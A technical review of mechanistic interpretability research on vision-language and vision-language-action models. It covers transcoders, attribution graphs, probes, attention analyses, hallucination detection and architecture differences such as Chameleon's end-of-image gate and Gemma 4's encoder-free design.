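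Computing time and manual work are the main obstacles to testing more cases. A graph for a simple image question takes 20 minutes on one H100, and collecting the activations needed to label about 1,000 features takes 20 GPU hours. A text passage of a few hundred tokens can provide hundreds of useful examples, while the 256 visual tokens of a simple picture may be no more informative than a single word. People then have to group similar features by hand, which makes quantitative evaluation difficult, according to Yang and colleagues. They studied only one model, whose graphs contained many near-duplicate visual features.

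### Comparing transcoders with SAEs

Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, trained transcoders and SAEs on every layer of the same Gemma 3 model. Both had 40,960 features per layer, with 64 active at a time. The training data was 200 million tokens of text and 300 million from image datasets. The SAEs reconstructed each MLP's output from the output itself, while the transcoders predicted it from the MLP's input. Both left almost the same share of the variance unexplained, 0.048 for the SAEs and 0.049 for the transcoders.

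The researchers then used both methods to find the image patches that mattered most to a word in a caption. They scored each patch $p$ with

$$S_p = \sum_{l}\sum_{i} f_i^{(l)}\,\big(d_i^{(l)} \cdot \nabla_{h^{(l)}}\, y\big)$$

where $f_i^{(l)}$ is feature $i$'s activation at the patch in layer $l$, and $d_i^{(l)}$ is its decoder direction. The gradient shows how the word's score $y$ would change with the MLP's output $h^{(l)}$. They set the one, five or ten highest-scoring patches to zero, and measured how far the word's probability fell and how much more uncertain the model became.

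In examples from Flickr30K, a collection of captioned photographs, removing the transcoder's patches usually had the larger effect. Damianos and colleagues conclude that transcoders give stronger and more stable results than SAEs. But they present this evidence as individual examples, with no average over the dataset. A few examples can't establish how large the advantage usually is, and they are even weaker evidence of stability.

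The scoring formula is another problem, because it adds up all the features at a patch. The sum of $f_i d_i$ over all features is simply the reconstructed output $\hat{h}$ minus the decoder's offset $b$, so

$$S_p = \sum_l \big(\hat{h}^{(l)} - b^{(l)}\big) \cdot \nabla_{h^{(l)}}\, y$$

This score doesn't depend on how a dictionary divides the output into features. Suppose one dictionary has activations of 2 and 1 on the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another has an activation of 1 on (2, 1). Both reconstruct (2, 1) without an offset, so if the gradient is (0.5, 1), both give the patch a score of 2. With the same gradients, the SAE and transcoder maps can therefore differ only because of reconstruction errors and offsets. Even a large average advantage for transcoders wouldn't show that their features are better units of explanation.

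As a control, Damianos and colleagues paired photographs with unrelated questions, such as "What is 20 + 30?" and "What is the capital of France?" Removing the patches that the transcoder ranked highest had almost no effect on the answer. This mainly shows that the model didn't need the image, since removing any other patches would probably have had little effect too. The graphs are better evidence for the method because they contained very few connections from the image to the answer. The researchers didn't run this control with SAEs.

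A harder control would use questions where the picture is relevant but the model could also guess the answer from the text alone. The graph would then have to show whether the model used the picture.

The transcoder features were also far from specific. Only 4 of the 40,960 were active for just one word or word fragment in the captions, while 51.4% were active for between 21 and 100. Expecting a feature to be active for only one word is very strict, since a good feature for dogs should respond to both "dog" and "puppy". But 45 features were active for all 2,413 words and fragments, so they can't each represent a single concept.

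### Frozen attention and the claim of causality

Both Gemma 3 studies describe their graphs as causal accounts of how the model processes images. Frozen attention limits this claim, because visual information can reach the words only through attention. Suppose the model is asked what color the dog is in a photograph of a brown dog and a black cat. A graph may connect the dog's patches to the answer "brown", but it can't explain why the attention heads copied information from the dog and not the cat.

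In the three-node example, the graph predicts that halving R's activation would lower the score for "Mars" from 8 to 4. But R may also help make the attention head attend to the planet. If the head's attention also fell from 0.5 to 0.25, M's activation would be 0.75 and the score would be only 2.

Ameisen and colleagues found the same problem in text. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph connected the answer "B" to features at option B but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers found many cases in which frozen attention made the graphs "essentially useless".

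*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by explaining attention patterns through interactions between features and adding them to the graph. An attention score compares two positions, so it depends on pairs of features, one from each position. This could require a lot of computation for images. With 48 active features at each position, comparing the last word with 256 visual tokens involves 48 × 48 × 256 = 589,824 pairs per head, even when counting features from only one layer. Neither Gemma 3 study includes such an analysis. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies transcoders to an image generator, also freezes attention for each prompt.

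Yang and colleagues ran all their interventions on the version of Gemma 3 in which transcoders had replaced the MLPs, so the change from Mars to Earth shows how the replacement model behaves. The original might react differently. Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs in the original language model, although they kept its attention weights fixed. A feature's influence in the graph correlated fairly well (0.72) with how much removing it affected later features.

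They also made the same changes in both the original model and the corrected replacement model. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The Mars features are in the middle of a 34-layer backbone, so the differences could become large before the output. Repeating the Earth test in the original Gemma 3, with attention free to change, would address both problems.

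Damianos and colleagues removed patches from the image but didn't change individual features. Their tests can show that a patch affects a word, but not that the effect passes through the features in the graph.

### Cross-layer transcoders

Near-duplicate features can arise because an ordinary transcoder covers only one layer. If several layers strengthen the same concept, each transcoder needs its own copy. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones:

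$$\hat{y}_\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, z_{\ell'}$$

Using ordinary transcoders, Ameisen and colleagues found a chain of seven Copenhagen features on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". Cross-layer transcoders replaced this chain with features in the first layer, which makes the graph easier to read but hides steps that the original model may carry out in sequence.

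In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) provide open-source software for training cross-layer transcoders and building graphs from them. They trained one for the language model Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100s, using 300 million tokens of text. They report results only for this model and GPT-2, and none involve images. Their graphs also hold attention patterns fixed.

In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) replaced the MLPs in CLIP's 12-layer ViT-B/32 image encoder with cross-layer transcoders and measured how well the encoder still classified images.

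| Accuracy | CIFAR-100 | COCO | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 61.7% | 43.1% | 80.4% |
| Cross-layer, class token only, all layers | 61.7% | 43.4% | 80.9% |
| Cross-layer, all tokens, last five layers | 62.1% | 43.1% | 80.4% |
| Cross-layer, all tokens, all layers | 51.1% | 39.1% | 68.9% |
| Ordinary transcoders, all tokens, all layers | 53.9% | 39.5% | 70.1% |

The good result for the class token is limited evidence of the transcoders' quality, because Gandelsman and colleagues found that the MLPs' direct contributions to this token matter little for accuracy in other CLIP models. Replacing the MLPs for the patches as well is a harder test, and doing so in all layers lowered accuracy by 4 to 12 points. Ordinary transcoders did slightly better in that test, so the main advantage of the cross-layer version is that it shows connections between layers.

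Chatzoudis and colleagues used it to measure how much each layer contributes to later MLP outputs. Most of the contribution came from the same layer for patches, but from many earlier layers for the class token. They didn't trace circuits of individual features, and they left attention and multimodal language models to future work. Yang and colleagues suggest cross-layer transcoders as a next step for Gemma 3, but neither group has yet trained one on a generative model's visual tokens.

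## When the model encodes what is in the image and still answers wrongly

When a generative model reports five fingers on a six-fingered hand, the error could have any of four causes. The encoder may not have represented the sixth finger. The connector may have lost it, for instance when Gemma 3 averages 16 patches into one visual token. The language backbone may encode the right count but not use it. Or the backbone may use the count, but it is outweighed by a language prior, which is a tendency towards the answer that usually goes with such a question or scene.

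| Fault | What would show it |
|---|---|
| The encoder never represents the detail | Probes on the patch vectors do no better than probes trained on shuffled answers, while the same probes succeed on another encoder |
| The connector loses it | Probes succeed before the connector and fail after it |
| The backbone holds it but doesn't use it | Probes succeed inside the backbone, but patching in the activations that carry a different count leaves the output scores unchanged |
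| A language prior overrides it | The right answer scores above unrelated answers, and weakening the prior lets it win |

The two backbone faults are easy to confuse because in both cases a probe finds the right count but the model answers wrongly. Suppose the right count is six and a prior adds 4 to the score for "five". If the visual evidence adds 2 to the score for "six", the scores for "five", "six" and "seven" are 4, 2 and 0. If the backbone doesn't use the evidence, they are 4, 0 and 0. The model answers "five" in both cases, but removing the prior would make it answer "six" only in the first.

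Probes can mislead both when they fail and when they succeed. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tested 14 frozen encoders and retrained each probe 1,000 times on shuffled answers to measure chance performance. It warns that a result near chance doesn't prove the information is absent, since the encoder may hold it in a form the probe can't read. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) notes that successful probes and steering can exaggerate a model's reliance on the image unless researchers also test the model with the image removed.

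### What the encoder supports and what the model answers

In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) compared four image encoders with the generative models built by connecting each one to the language model Vicuna. Training changed only the connector, so any difference between an encoder and its generative model had to arise after the encoder.

Three of the six tasks involved matching points. The model saw one image with a marked dot and another with four lettered dots, and had to choose the matching letter. To test the encoder alone, the researchers took its patch vector at the marked dot and chose the option with the highest cosine similarity to it. Testing the encoder required training only for the depth task, where a small network learned to predict distances from the encoder's output. The researchers also gave the full model a blank image to see how well it could do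 by guessing. Each cell gives the percent accuracy of the encoder alone, the full model, and the full model with a blank image.

| Task | Chance | With CLIP | With DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match parts of similar objects | 25 | 38.4 / 29.7 / 29.8 | 53.6 / 22.5 / 29.8 |
| Match points in two views of a scene | 25 | 53.2 / 18.1 / 24.5 | 81.9 / 17.0 / 25.1 |
| Match parts with the same function | 25 | 29.5 / 17.1 / 14.9 | 41.1 / 15.5 / 15.4 |
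| Choose the closer object | 50 | 85.2 / 62.3 / 61.8 | 88.7 / 65.3 / 59.7 |
| Choose the matching art style | 50 | 76.1 / 53.8 / 43.9 | 67.5 / 53.0 / 44.6 |
| Find the image of a different object | 25–33 | 50.3 / 32.8 / 30.7 | 59.8 / 31.5 / 31.1 |

The full models did much worse than their encoders, and usually little or no better with the image than without it. Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose encoders were trained together with the rest of the model, showed the same kind of drop. The exception was matching parts by function with SigLIP, where the encoder alone scored 24.8%, no better than chance, so the encoder may be at fault there too.

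Fu and colleagues then looked for where the models lost the information. Their readouts worked about as well after the connector and through most of the backbone, which is evidence against a faulty connector. Learned additions to the prompt helped little. They then fine-tuned the encoder, the connector or the backbone on 5,000 examples per task, changing the same number of weights each time. Fine-tuning the backbone gave the largest improvement on most tasks.

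Fine-tuning the backbone also reduced the models' bias towards certain letters. The researchers measured this bias as the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between how often the model chooses each letter and how often that letter is correct. If each of four letters is correct 25% of the time and a model chooses A 70% of the time and the others 10% each, the distance is 0.45. On the task about points in two views of a scene, fine-tuning reduced the distance from 0.494 to 0.121. On the depth task, where there was little bias to begin with, it rose from 0.043 to 0.103.

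These tests strongly suggest that the backbone fails to use available information, but the comparison favours the encoder. For point matching, the researchers supplied the exact position of every dot, while the full model had to find the dots, read their letters and compare them. After fine-tuning, the backbone attended more to the dots and letters, so the original model may have had some trouble finding them. The easiest component to repair may also not be the one at fault. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, weakened the visual representations in three models with CLIP encoders and found that the backbone could largely compensate.

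Other studies also place much of the loss after the encoder. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) found that simple probes before and after the connector could solve two tasks that the full models often failed, including judging whether two circles overlap. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) used probes on four models and reached a similar conclusion about judging a surface's slant from its texture.

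*Response Wide Shut?* (2025) traced the information through to the written answer. On Pascal VOC, a set of photographs of common objects, probes on BLIP-2 scored 98.0% at the encoder and 99.0% after the connector, but only 57.6% at the response stage, and the written answers scored 38.0%. For InstructBLIP, the response probe scored 95.0% and the written answers 70.0%. It therefore seems that BLIP-2 loses much of the information inside the backbone, while most of InstructBLIP's loss happens in the last step, when the model produces words. The study also found that encoders often fail to capture how objects are arranged, so a model's errors on spatial questions may come from the encoder.

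Perhaps the backbone fails because it depends on names. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) found that models did much better with things they could name than with things they couldn't, although probes found enough information for both. Teaching the models arbitrary names for new shapes closed much of the gap. But names can't fully explain Fu and colleagues' results, because their models were also near chance at matching parts that are easy to name, such as an animal's left leg.

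### Attention on the right part of the image

Fu and colleagues' probes show what information is available, but not whether the model attends to it. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined attention using VisualCoT, a dataset in which people have marked the part of each image that contains the answer. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the early layers attended mainly to the text, while layers 16 to 26 concentrated on small areas of the image that matched the marked evidence. In several model families, deeper layers gave the evidence more attention than the rest of the image even when the answer was wrong.

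Liu and colleagues conclude that the models often perceive the evidence but fail to use it. Attention to the right place is weak evidence that a model has perceived what is there correctly, because it can attend to a number plate and still misread it. Attention to the image in the deepest layers may also matter little, since a larger LLaVA model could give short answers without its visual tokens in those layers.

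Using about 100 labelled examples, the researchers found the 10% of layers whose attention best picked out the evidence. For each new image, they averaged the attention in those layers, removed isolated spikes, smoothed the result and used it to highlight part of the image. They report that running the models again on the highlighted images improved accuracy in LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models.

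This supports the claim that the attention contains useful information about where to look. It doesn't show that the original error arose in the backbone, because highlighting changes the pixels and therefore the encoder's output. Applying the same emphasis directly to the visual tokens would keep the encoder's output fixed.

### What reinforcement learning changes

Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) came closer to such a test in *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B in three games and a simulated house using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at a task. In one game, FrozenLake, the model has to cross a grid without falling into holes, and its success rate rose from 15.6% to 78.1%. Reinforcement learning also improved the model's answers to separate questions about single images from these environments by up to about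 11 percentage points, while training on expert demonstrations didn't improve them.

To locate the change, the researchers trained probes on the encoder and two of the backbone's 36 layers at 11 stages of training.

| Probe accuracy | Encoder, throughout | Layer 17, start to end | Layer 35, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holes in FrozenLake | 66–69% | 81% → 92% | 81% → 86% |
| Boxes in Sokoban | 21–24% | 48% → 64% | 46% → 61% |

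Even before this training, a probe on layer 17 could read the number of holes in 81% of cases, while the model answered only 28.9% of the questions correctly. This is strong evidence that the backbone holds information it doesn't use well.

The encoder figures also show why a probe's poor result doesn't prove that information is missing. The probes did much better on the backbone from the start, even though the backbone receives the picture only through the encoder and so can't add information about the boxes. The backbone must have put the information into a form that the probes could read more easily. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) likewise found that the backbone refines visual information, although some of the visual information in the backbone makes perception worse.

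The title's claim that reinforcement learning doesn't teach perception therefore applies at most to the encoder. Even there, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, an unchanged probe score can't rule out other changes. In the backbone, the count became easier to read, which one could reasonably call better perception.

Attention to the image changed little during training. The researchers divided the average attention that visual tokens receive by the average for all tokens, a measure from Liu and colleagues. This ratio rose from 0.340 to 0.358, while the ratio for text fell from 2.698 to 2.660. To test whether more attention to the image could improve the answers, the researchers added a constant to the original model's attention scores for visual tokens in the second half of the backbone. If a head gives the image 20% of its attention, a constant of 1 raises this to about 40%.

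Increasing attention to the image raised accuracy from 28.9% to 33.9% in FrozenLake and by 1.1 to 2.9 points in the other three environments. Increasing attention to the text never raised accuracy, and in FrozenLake lowered it to 23.3%. This is direct evidence that too little attention to the image contributes to the errors. But the FrozenLake percentages are all multiples of 1/180, so the gain there is probably nine more correct answers out of 180.

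The added attention can also be much larger than the change that reinforcement learning caused. When the researchers trained the constant instead of choosing it from a list, the ratio for visual tokens in Sokoban rose 54%, from 0.411 to 0.632, compared with 5% during reinforcement learning. The experiment therefore shows that more attention can help, but not that the small shift during reinforcement learning explains most of the improvement.

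### Detecting and removing hallucinated objects

A model can also describe something that isn't in the picture. In 2024, Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues applied the logit lens to visual tokens and found that it gave higher probabilities to real objects than to hallucinated ones. To remove a hallucinated object, they took a text vector $t$ for its name and subtracted the matching component from each visual token $h$:

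$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot t}{\lVert t \rVert^2}\,t$$

If $h$ is (3, 4) and $t$ is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4), which has no component in the object's direction. These edits reduced hallucinations on COCO photographs by up to 25.7% while preserving the model's performance. A successful edit shows that changing the visual tokens can prevent the error, but not whether the encoder's output was misleading or the backbone added the object from learned associations, because the backbone's layers also change the visual tokens.

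A later study by Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues, *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, found that models recalled half as many facts about something when they had to recognise it from an image. These failures correlated with distinct patterns in the models' internal states.

Damianos and colleagues tried to detect hallucinations from the structure of Gemma 3's attribution graphs. They used 150 answers to questions from HaloQuest, a benchmark designed to provoke hallucinations. GPT-5's annotations labelled 50 as correct and 100 as hallucinated. For each answer, they measured five properties of the graph:

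| Average value | Correct | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Number of nodes along a path | 3.138 | 3.129 |
| Number of layers a path crosses | 32.30 | 32.34 |
| Distance between the tokens a path connects | 69.6 | 64.5 |
| Entropy, or how evenly activation is spread over features | 3.748 | 3.705 |
| Share of activation in the strongest feature | 0.0502 | 0.0531 |

Only the last three differences were statistically significant. A logistic regression that combines the five measures into one score reached an AUC of 0.68, meaning that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer would score higher than a randomly chosen correct one 68% of the time. The random baseline scored 0.55 rather than the 0.50 expected from guessing, which shows how noisy results are at this sample size. For 50 correct and 100 hallucinated answers, a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.59 to 0.77.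 The graphs therefore probably contain some information about whether an answer is hallucinated, but the classifier is too weak to be useful in practice, since its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct and hallucinated answers) was only 60%.

Damianos and colleagues compared the classifier only with random guessing and with always predicting a hallucination. They could also have compared it with detectors that need much less computation, such as the probability that Gemma 3 gave its own answer, a probe on its activations, or the logit-lens probabilities that Jiang and colleagues used. Length is another simple baseline, because the distance between tokens influenced the classifier most and could be larger just because a question or answer is longer. Without these comparisons, the result doesn't show that building a graph helps. The label "hallucinated" also covers all four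 faults, so even a much better classifier wouldn't identify which one had occurred.

### The six-fingered hand

If a model keeps its answer after a change to the image has made that answer wrong, this suggests a strong prior. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) found this behaviour in many models using visual illusions. But the paper also lists low resolution and poorly separated visual representations as possible causes, so the behaviour alone can't show which one is responsible.

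*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* examined one such error in Gemma 3. Given a picture of a six-fingered hand and the prompt "The number of fingers in the image is", the model answered 5. The circuit graph showed a path from the visual tokens, through features for the number five and the appearance of a hand, to the output "5", but it contained no feature for six.

Yang and colleagues give different explanations for the error. In the main text, they attribute it both to an encoder that emphasises "hand" and to backbone circuits that strengthen this emphasis until "five" dominates. In one part of the appendix, they leave open whether the encoder represented the sixth finger too weakly or the model did not use that information. In another part, they lean towards the encoder as the cause, because the backbone has features for groups of three and could presumably represent a count if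 the encoder supplied one.

The graph can't settle this because it starts at the visual tokens. It omits the computation inside the encoder, so it can't distinguish a detail the encoder missed from one lost when the connector averaged the patches. The missing "six" feature is also weak evidence. The transcoders may not have learned such a feature, the model may represent the count through several other features, or pruning may have removed the "six" feature from the graph.

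The output scores are more informative. "6" scored no higher than unrelated digits such as 7 and 1. If evidence for six had reached the output but been outweighed by evidence for five, we would expect "6" to score above those digits. A low score doesn't show that the features for six were ever more active, although the main text describes them as suppressed. The evidence therefore supports a strong association between hands and five, but not competition at the output between "five" and a correctly represented "six". The count may have been lost in the encoder or the connector, or the backbone may have represented it without using it.

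Research on other counting errors often points to the backbone. *Response Wide Shut?* attributes the loss in counting to the language decoder, and *Seen but Unsaid* cites 2026 research that places the problem in the step that turns an internal count into a number word. Neither result can show what happened with this hand.

To find out, researchers could edit photographs of many hands so that each has a five-fingered and a six-fingered version. They could train probes on some of the hands and test them on the others, first on the encoder's patch vectors, then on the 256 visual tokens, then in each layer of the backbone. The first place where the probes fail would suggest where to look for the loss of information. If the probes succeed throughout, the researchers could suppress the "five" features and compare the scores for the other digits. If only the score for "6" rose, the count had reached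 the output but the prior had outweighed it. If the scores for "4", "6" and "7" rose equally, the backbone probably wasn't using the count it encoded.

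## Whether the findings hold for other architectures

The proposed test for the six-fingered hand follows a detail from the encoder, through the connector, into the language backbone. It works only for models that have these parts. Most findings about generative models rest on four assumptions about how the model is built:

| Assumption | What depends on it | A model without it |
|---|---|---|
| A separately trained image encoder | Contributions of encoder heads, encoder SAEs, steering before the connector | Gemma 4 12B |
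| A connector | Tests that compare probes before and after it | Chameleon |
| A backbone that first learned from text alone | Text-trained SAEs on visual tokens, comparisons with the original language model | Chameleon, Emu3 |
| One-way attention | The account of two routes from image to answer | PaliGemma |

### Models trained on images and text from the start

Meta's Chameleon and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's Emu3 learned from images and text together and can generate both. They use an image tokenizer instead of a CLIP-style encoder. The tokenizer turns an image into a sequence of codes from a fixed list, and a single transformer predicts both image codes and words. An end-of-image token separates the image from the text that follows.

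In *The Narrow Gate*, Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024) compared these models with four built on existing language models: LLaVA-OneVision, Pixtral, Janus and VILA-U. They blocked attention from text tokens either to the end-of-image token alone or to all the image tokens before it. Each test used 2,000 examples. The table gives accuracy for VQAv2 questions and CIDEr scores for COCO captions.

| | Nothing blocked | End-of-image token blocked | All image tokens blocked |
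|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B, questions | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Chameleon-7B, captions | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Emu3, questions | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Emu3, captions | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| LLaVA, questions | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| LLaVA, captions | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

In Chameleon, blocking the end-of-image token did more damage than blocking all the image tokens. When the image tokens were blocked, the end-of-image token could still attend to the picture, so it could collect information and pass it on to the text. Serra and colleagues call this token a narrow gate. In LLaVA, blocking it made almost no difference.

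The result for Emu3 is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Serra and colleagues write that performance fell by roughly half across tasks, but accuracy on questions fell by only 16%, and blocking the image tokens lowered that accuracy more. Emu3 therefore seems to use the gate mainly for captions. The researchers had also fine-tuned the image-generating version of Emu3 to handle both tasks, so the released models may behave differently.

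LLaVA's score of 0.00 on questions is suspiciously low, because many VQAv2 questions have yes-or-no answers and a model that guessed without the picture should get some right. The knockout probably stopped LLaVA from answering normally, as happened in Kaduri and colleagues' experiment when InternVL2 began to output apologies. The two kinds of model still clearly differ, because LLaVA did not need the end-of-image token in any of these tests.

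Patching gives more direct evidence about what the token carries. Serra and colleagues ran the models on pairs of animal photographs with the prompt "This animal is a", then copied the end-of-image token's vector from one run into the other at a single layer. In the best layers, the model then preferred the name of the animal whose vector was copied in about 90% of cases for Chameleon and 75% for Emu3. Patching had no measurable effect in LLaVA. The test required only the name of one animal, so it doesn't show whether the token also carries small details or the positions of several objects.

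Attention weights would have identified the wrong token. In Chameleon's middle and late layers, the last image token received 66 to 86% of the text's attention to the image. To find out what each token represented, Serra and colleagues looked up the 30 images with the most similar vectors at the same position and counted how many showed the same class. The share was close to zero for the last image token but above 0.4 for the end-of-image token.

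Serra and colleagues suggest three possible causes of the gate: training to generate images, training from scratch on both images and text, and using an image tokenizer that captures low-level detail. Janus and VILA-U also generate images but have no gate, so image generation alone can't be enough. The other two occur together in Chameleon and Emu3, and separating them would require a model trained from scratch with a SigLIP-style encoder. The architecture doesn't make the gate inevitable. When the researchers fine-tuned a model with the end-of-image token masked, it learned to send the information through other tokens and recovered most of its performance.

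These results are also relevant to whether visual tokens can be read as language. The median cosine similarity between image and text vectors stayed below 0.10 in every layer of Chameleon but rose from 0.2 to 0.5 in LLaVA. SAEs trained on text should therefore work poorly on Chameleon's visual tokens, which fits *SAE-V*'s finding that these tokens activated abnormally many entries in one such SAE. Subtracting each modality's average vector before comparing, as Wybitul and colleagues did for Gemma 3, would show whether the directions for individual concepts also differ.

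### A model without an image encoder

In June 2026, Google's *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* described a model with no separate image or audio encoder. The model cuts an image into blocks of 48 by 48 pixels, each with 6,912 colour values. A single matrix multiplication turns each block into a visual token, and the model then adds the block's position and normalises the result. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, this step has 35 million parameters and replaces an encoder with 550 million.

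The larger Gemma 4 models with an encoder also give the backbone one visual token per 48-by-48 block, but they start with 16-pixel patches and process them through 27 encoder layers before averaging each group of nine. Their visual tokens can therefore already represent "cat". A linear map can't do this, because if it gives +2 for a dark whisker on a grey background, it gives −2 for a whisker that is brighter than the background by the same amount. Without an encoder, recognition has to happen in the backbone, and Google writes that the backbone takes over visual processing.

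Several methods cannot be applied to a model without a separate image encoder. Such a model has no pooled image vector to split into contributions from heads, no shared space in which to compare a picture with a caption, and no encoder output to steer before it reaches the connector. Yang and colleagues' heat maps for transcoder features also depend on attention in Gemma 3's encoder. Probes could still find where a detail is lost, but they would compare early and late layers of one network instead of an encoder and a backbone.

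Researchers could still use lenses, backbone SAEs, transcoders, attention knockout and patching. Circuit tracing might explain more, because the graph would start almost at the pixels. For an image of a six-fingered hand, the graph could include the steps that find edges and separate the fingers, which are missing from Gemma 3's graph. Researchers would have to train new transcoders for these features.

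Researchers could also use the 12B model to test why visual tokens are readable so early in other models. If the encoder's processing explains the Mid-Layer Leap that Krojer and colleagues found, the 12B model's visual tokens should be unreadable at the input and become readable only after several layers. The 31-billion-parameter version would make a useful comparison because it has an encoder and, according to Google's developer guide, the same decoder structure. The two models also differ in size and training, so a difference in readability could not be attributed to the encoder alone.

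Benchmark results suggest that the backbone doesn't fully replace what the encoder did. On InfographicVQA, which tests questions about charts and posters, reducing the maximum number of visual tokens from 1,120 to 280 lowered the 12B model's score from 88.4 to 58.7. The same reduction lowered the scores of the four versions with encoders by 9.2 to 19.3 points. An encoder may extract more from a small picture, but the scores can't show which information the 12B model loses.

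### Attention in both directions

In PaliGemma, visual tokens can also attend to the question, which creates a third possible route to the answer. For "What colour is the dog?", the request for a colour can lead the dog's visual tokens to encode the relevant information before the final position attends to them. Stopping the question tokens from attending to the image would leave this route open, so researchers would also have to stop the visual tokens from attending to the question.

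Gemma 3 is an intermediate case. Information from the image can still reach the answer only by the same two routes as in LLaVA, but visual tokens attend to each other in both directions, so information about an object can spread to any part of the image. Neo and colleagues' finding that LLaVA keeps information about small objects near their original positions therefore needs to be tested separately in Gemma 3. The direction of attention matters even more in models without an encoder. If patches could attend only to earlier ones, the model could never use the bottom of a picture to interpret the top.

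### Models that output robot actions

A vision-language-action model receives camera images and an instruction, such as "put the soup in the basket", and outputs movements for a robot. Developers usually make one by training a vision-language model on recorded demonstrations. Some of these models represent movements as special tokens in their vocabulary. Others add an action expert, a module that uses the vision-language model's activations to produce a short sequence of movements.

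In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) examined whether word meanings remain after this training. They described each MLP neuron by the vocabulary entries closest to the vector it writes. Neurons with a recognisable pattern in their top entries were about as common in the robot model π0 as in PaliGemma, the model it started from.

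They then chose 10 or 20 neurons related to "fast" or "slow" and set their activations to a fixed value. In a simulation with the 7-billion-parameter OpenVLA, the "fast" neurons produced movements 28% larger on average than the "slow" ones. The effect varied, with standardised differences ranging from −0.09 to 1.42.

In tests of the 3-billion-parameter π0-FAST on a real robot arm, steering the "low" neurons produced the lowest path, and steering the "slow" neurons produced the smallest steps. Steering the "high" and "fast" neurons had little effect. Random neurons also had little effect, and this comparison makes the experiment better controlled than many of the steering experiments on LLaVA. But each condition had only ten runs. In the speed test, the arm followed the unsteered commands while the researchers recorded the steered ones, so the test doesn't show how the arm would move under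 steering.

Steering shows that these models can connect a concept with a movement, but not that they follow their instructions. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) tested this by removing the instruction from five models' inputs. On one set of simulated tasks, where the scene made the goal fairly clear, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell only from 100% to 96%. On another, where the same scene allowed several goals, it fell from 98% to 12%. SmolVLA's success rate, however, fell from 89.2% to zero even on the first set. A simple probe could identify the type of instruction with over 99% accuracy in every model, so the models encode instructions that they sometimes don't use.

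In another experiment, they recorded a model's activations during one task and inserted them while the robot faced a different scene and instruction. In π0.5, the movements followed the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 cases. The rates were 52.1% for SmolVLA and 57.0% for GR00T N1.5. In a test with a real robot arm, they moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres after the recording. When they inserted the recorded activations, the arm went to the object's original position in all 50 trials.

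Grant and colleagues conclude that the models learn movements tied to fixed coordinates. For π0.5, however, they replaced activations at layers 16 and 17 of an 18-layer action expert, at every position that produces a movement. Activations this close to the output may already contain the finished movement, so inserting them would replay it regardless of how the model represented the object. Without the insertion, the arm went to the object's new position, so the model uses the object's location in ordinary runs. Inserting activations only in early layers would better test whether the model represents a goal separately from a path.

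In the same study, the researchers found reason for caution about averaging activations over positions. They passed activations through an SAE while the robot worked, either one position at a time or after averaging them over all positions. The table gives the share of tasks completed.

| | One position at a time | Averaged |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 81% | 3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 80% | 7% |
| SmolVLA | 67.2% | 66.4% |
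| GR00T N1.5 | 80% | 83% |
| X-VLA | 51% | 80% |

Averaging can remove the timing of a movement. If a feature for closing the gripper has activations of 0, 0, 4 and 0 at four successive steps, the average is 1 at every step, and the information about when to close it is lost. The SAE for π0.5 still captured over 95% of the variance, because it had to reconstruct only the average. But the damage occurred in just two of the five models, and in OpenVLA-OFT it disappeared when the researchers wrote the result back as a residual instead of replacing the activations. The effect of averaging therefore has to be checked in each model.

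In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) took 10,000 recorded steps from simulated tasks and changed the instruction in five ways: a synonym, a more general word, a reversed direction, an object absent from the scene, or no text. They then patched activations in the action experts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 and measured the error between the predicted movement and the original demonstration.

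Reversing a direction, such as "left" to "right", had the largest estimated effects in the early layers of both models. Naming an absent object had surprisingly little effect. In GR00T, the effect was about the same as that of using a synonym, which suggests that the model relied on the scene to identify the object. The study can't show whether either model understood the directions. Error is measured against a demonstration that still goes left, so it is large whether the robot correctly moves right or is confused by the change. Letting the robot complete the task would distinguish these cases.

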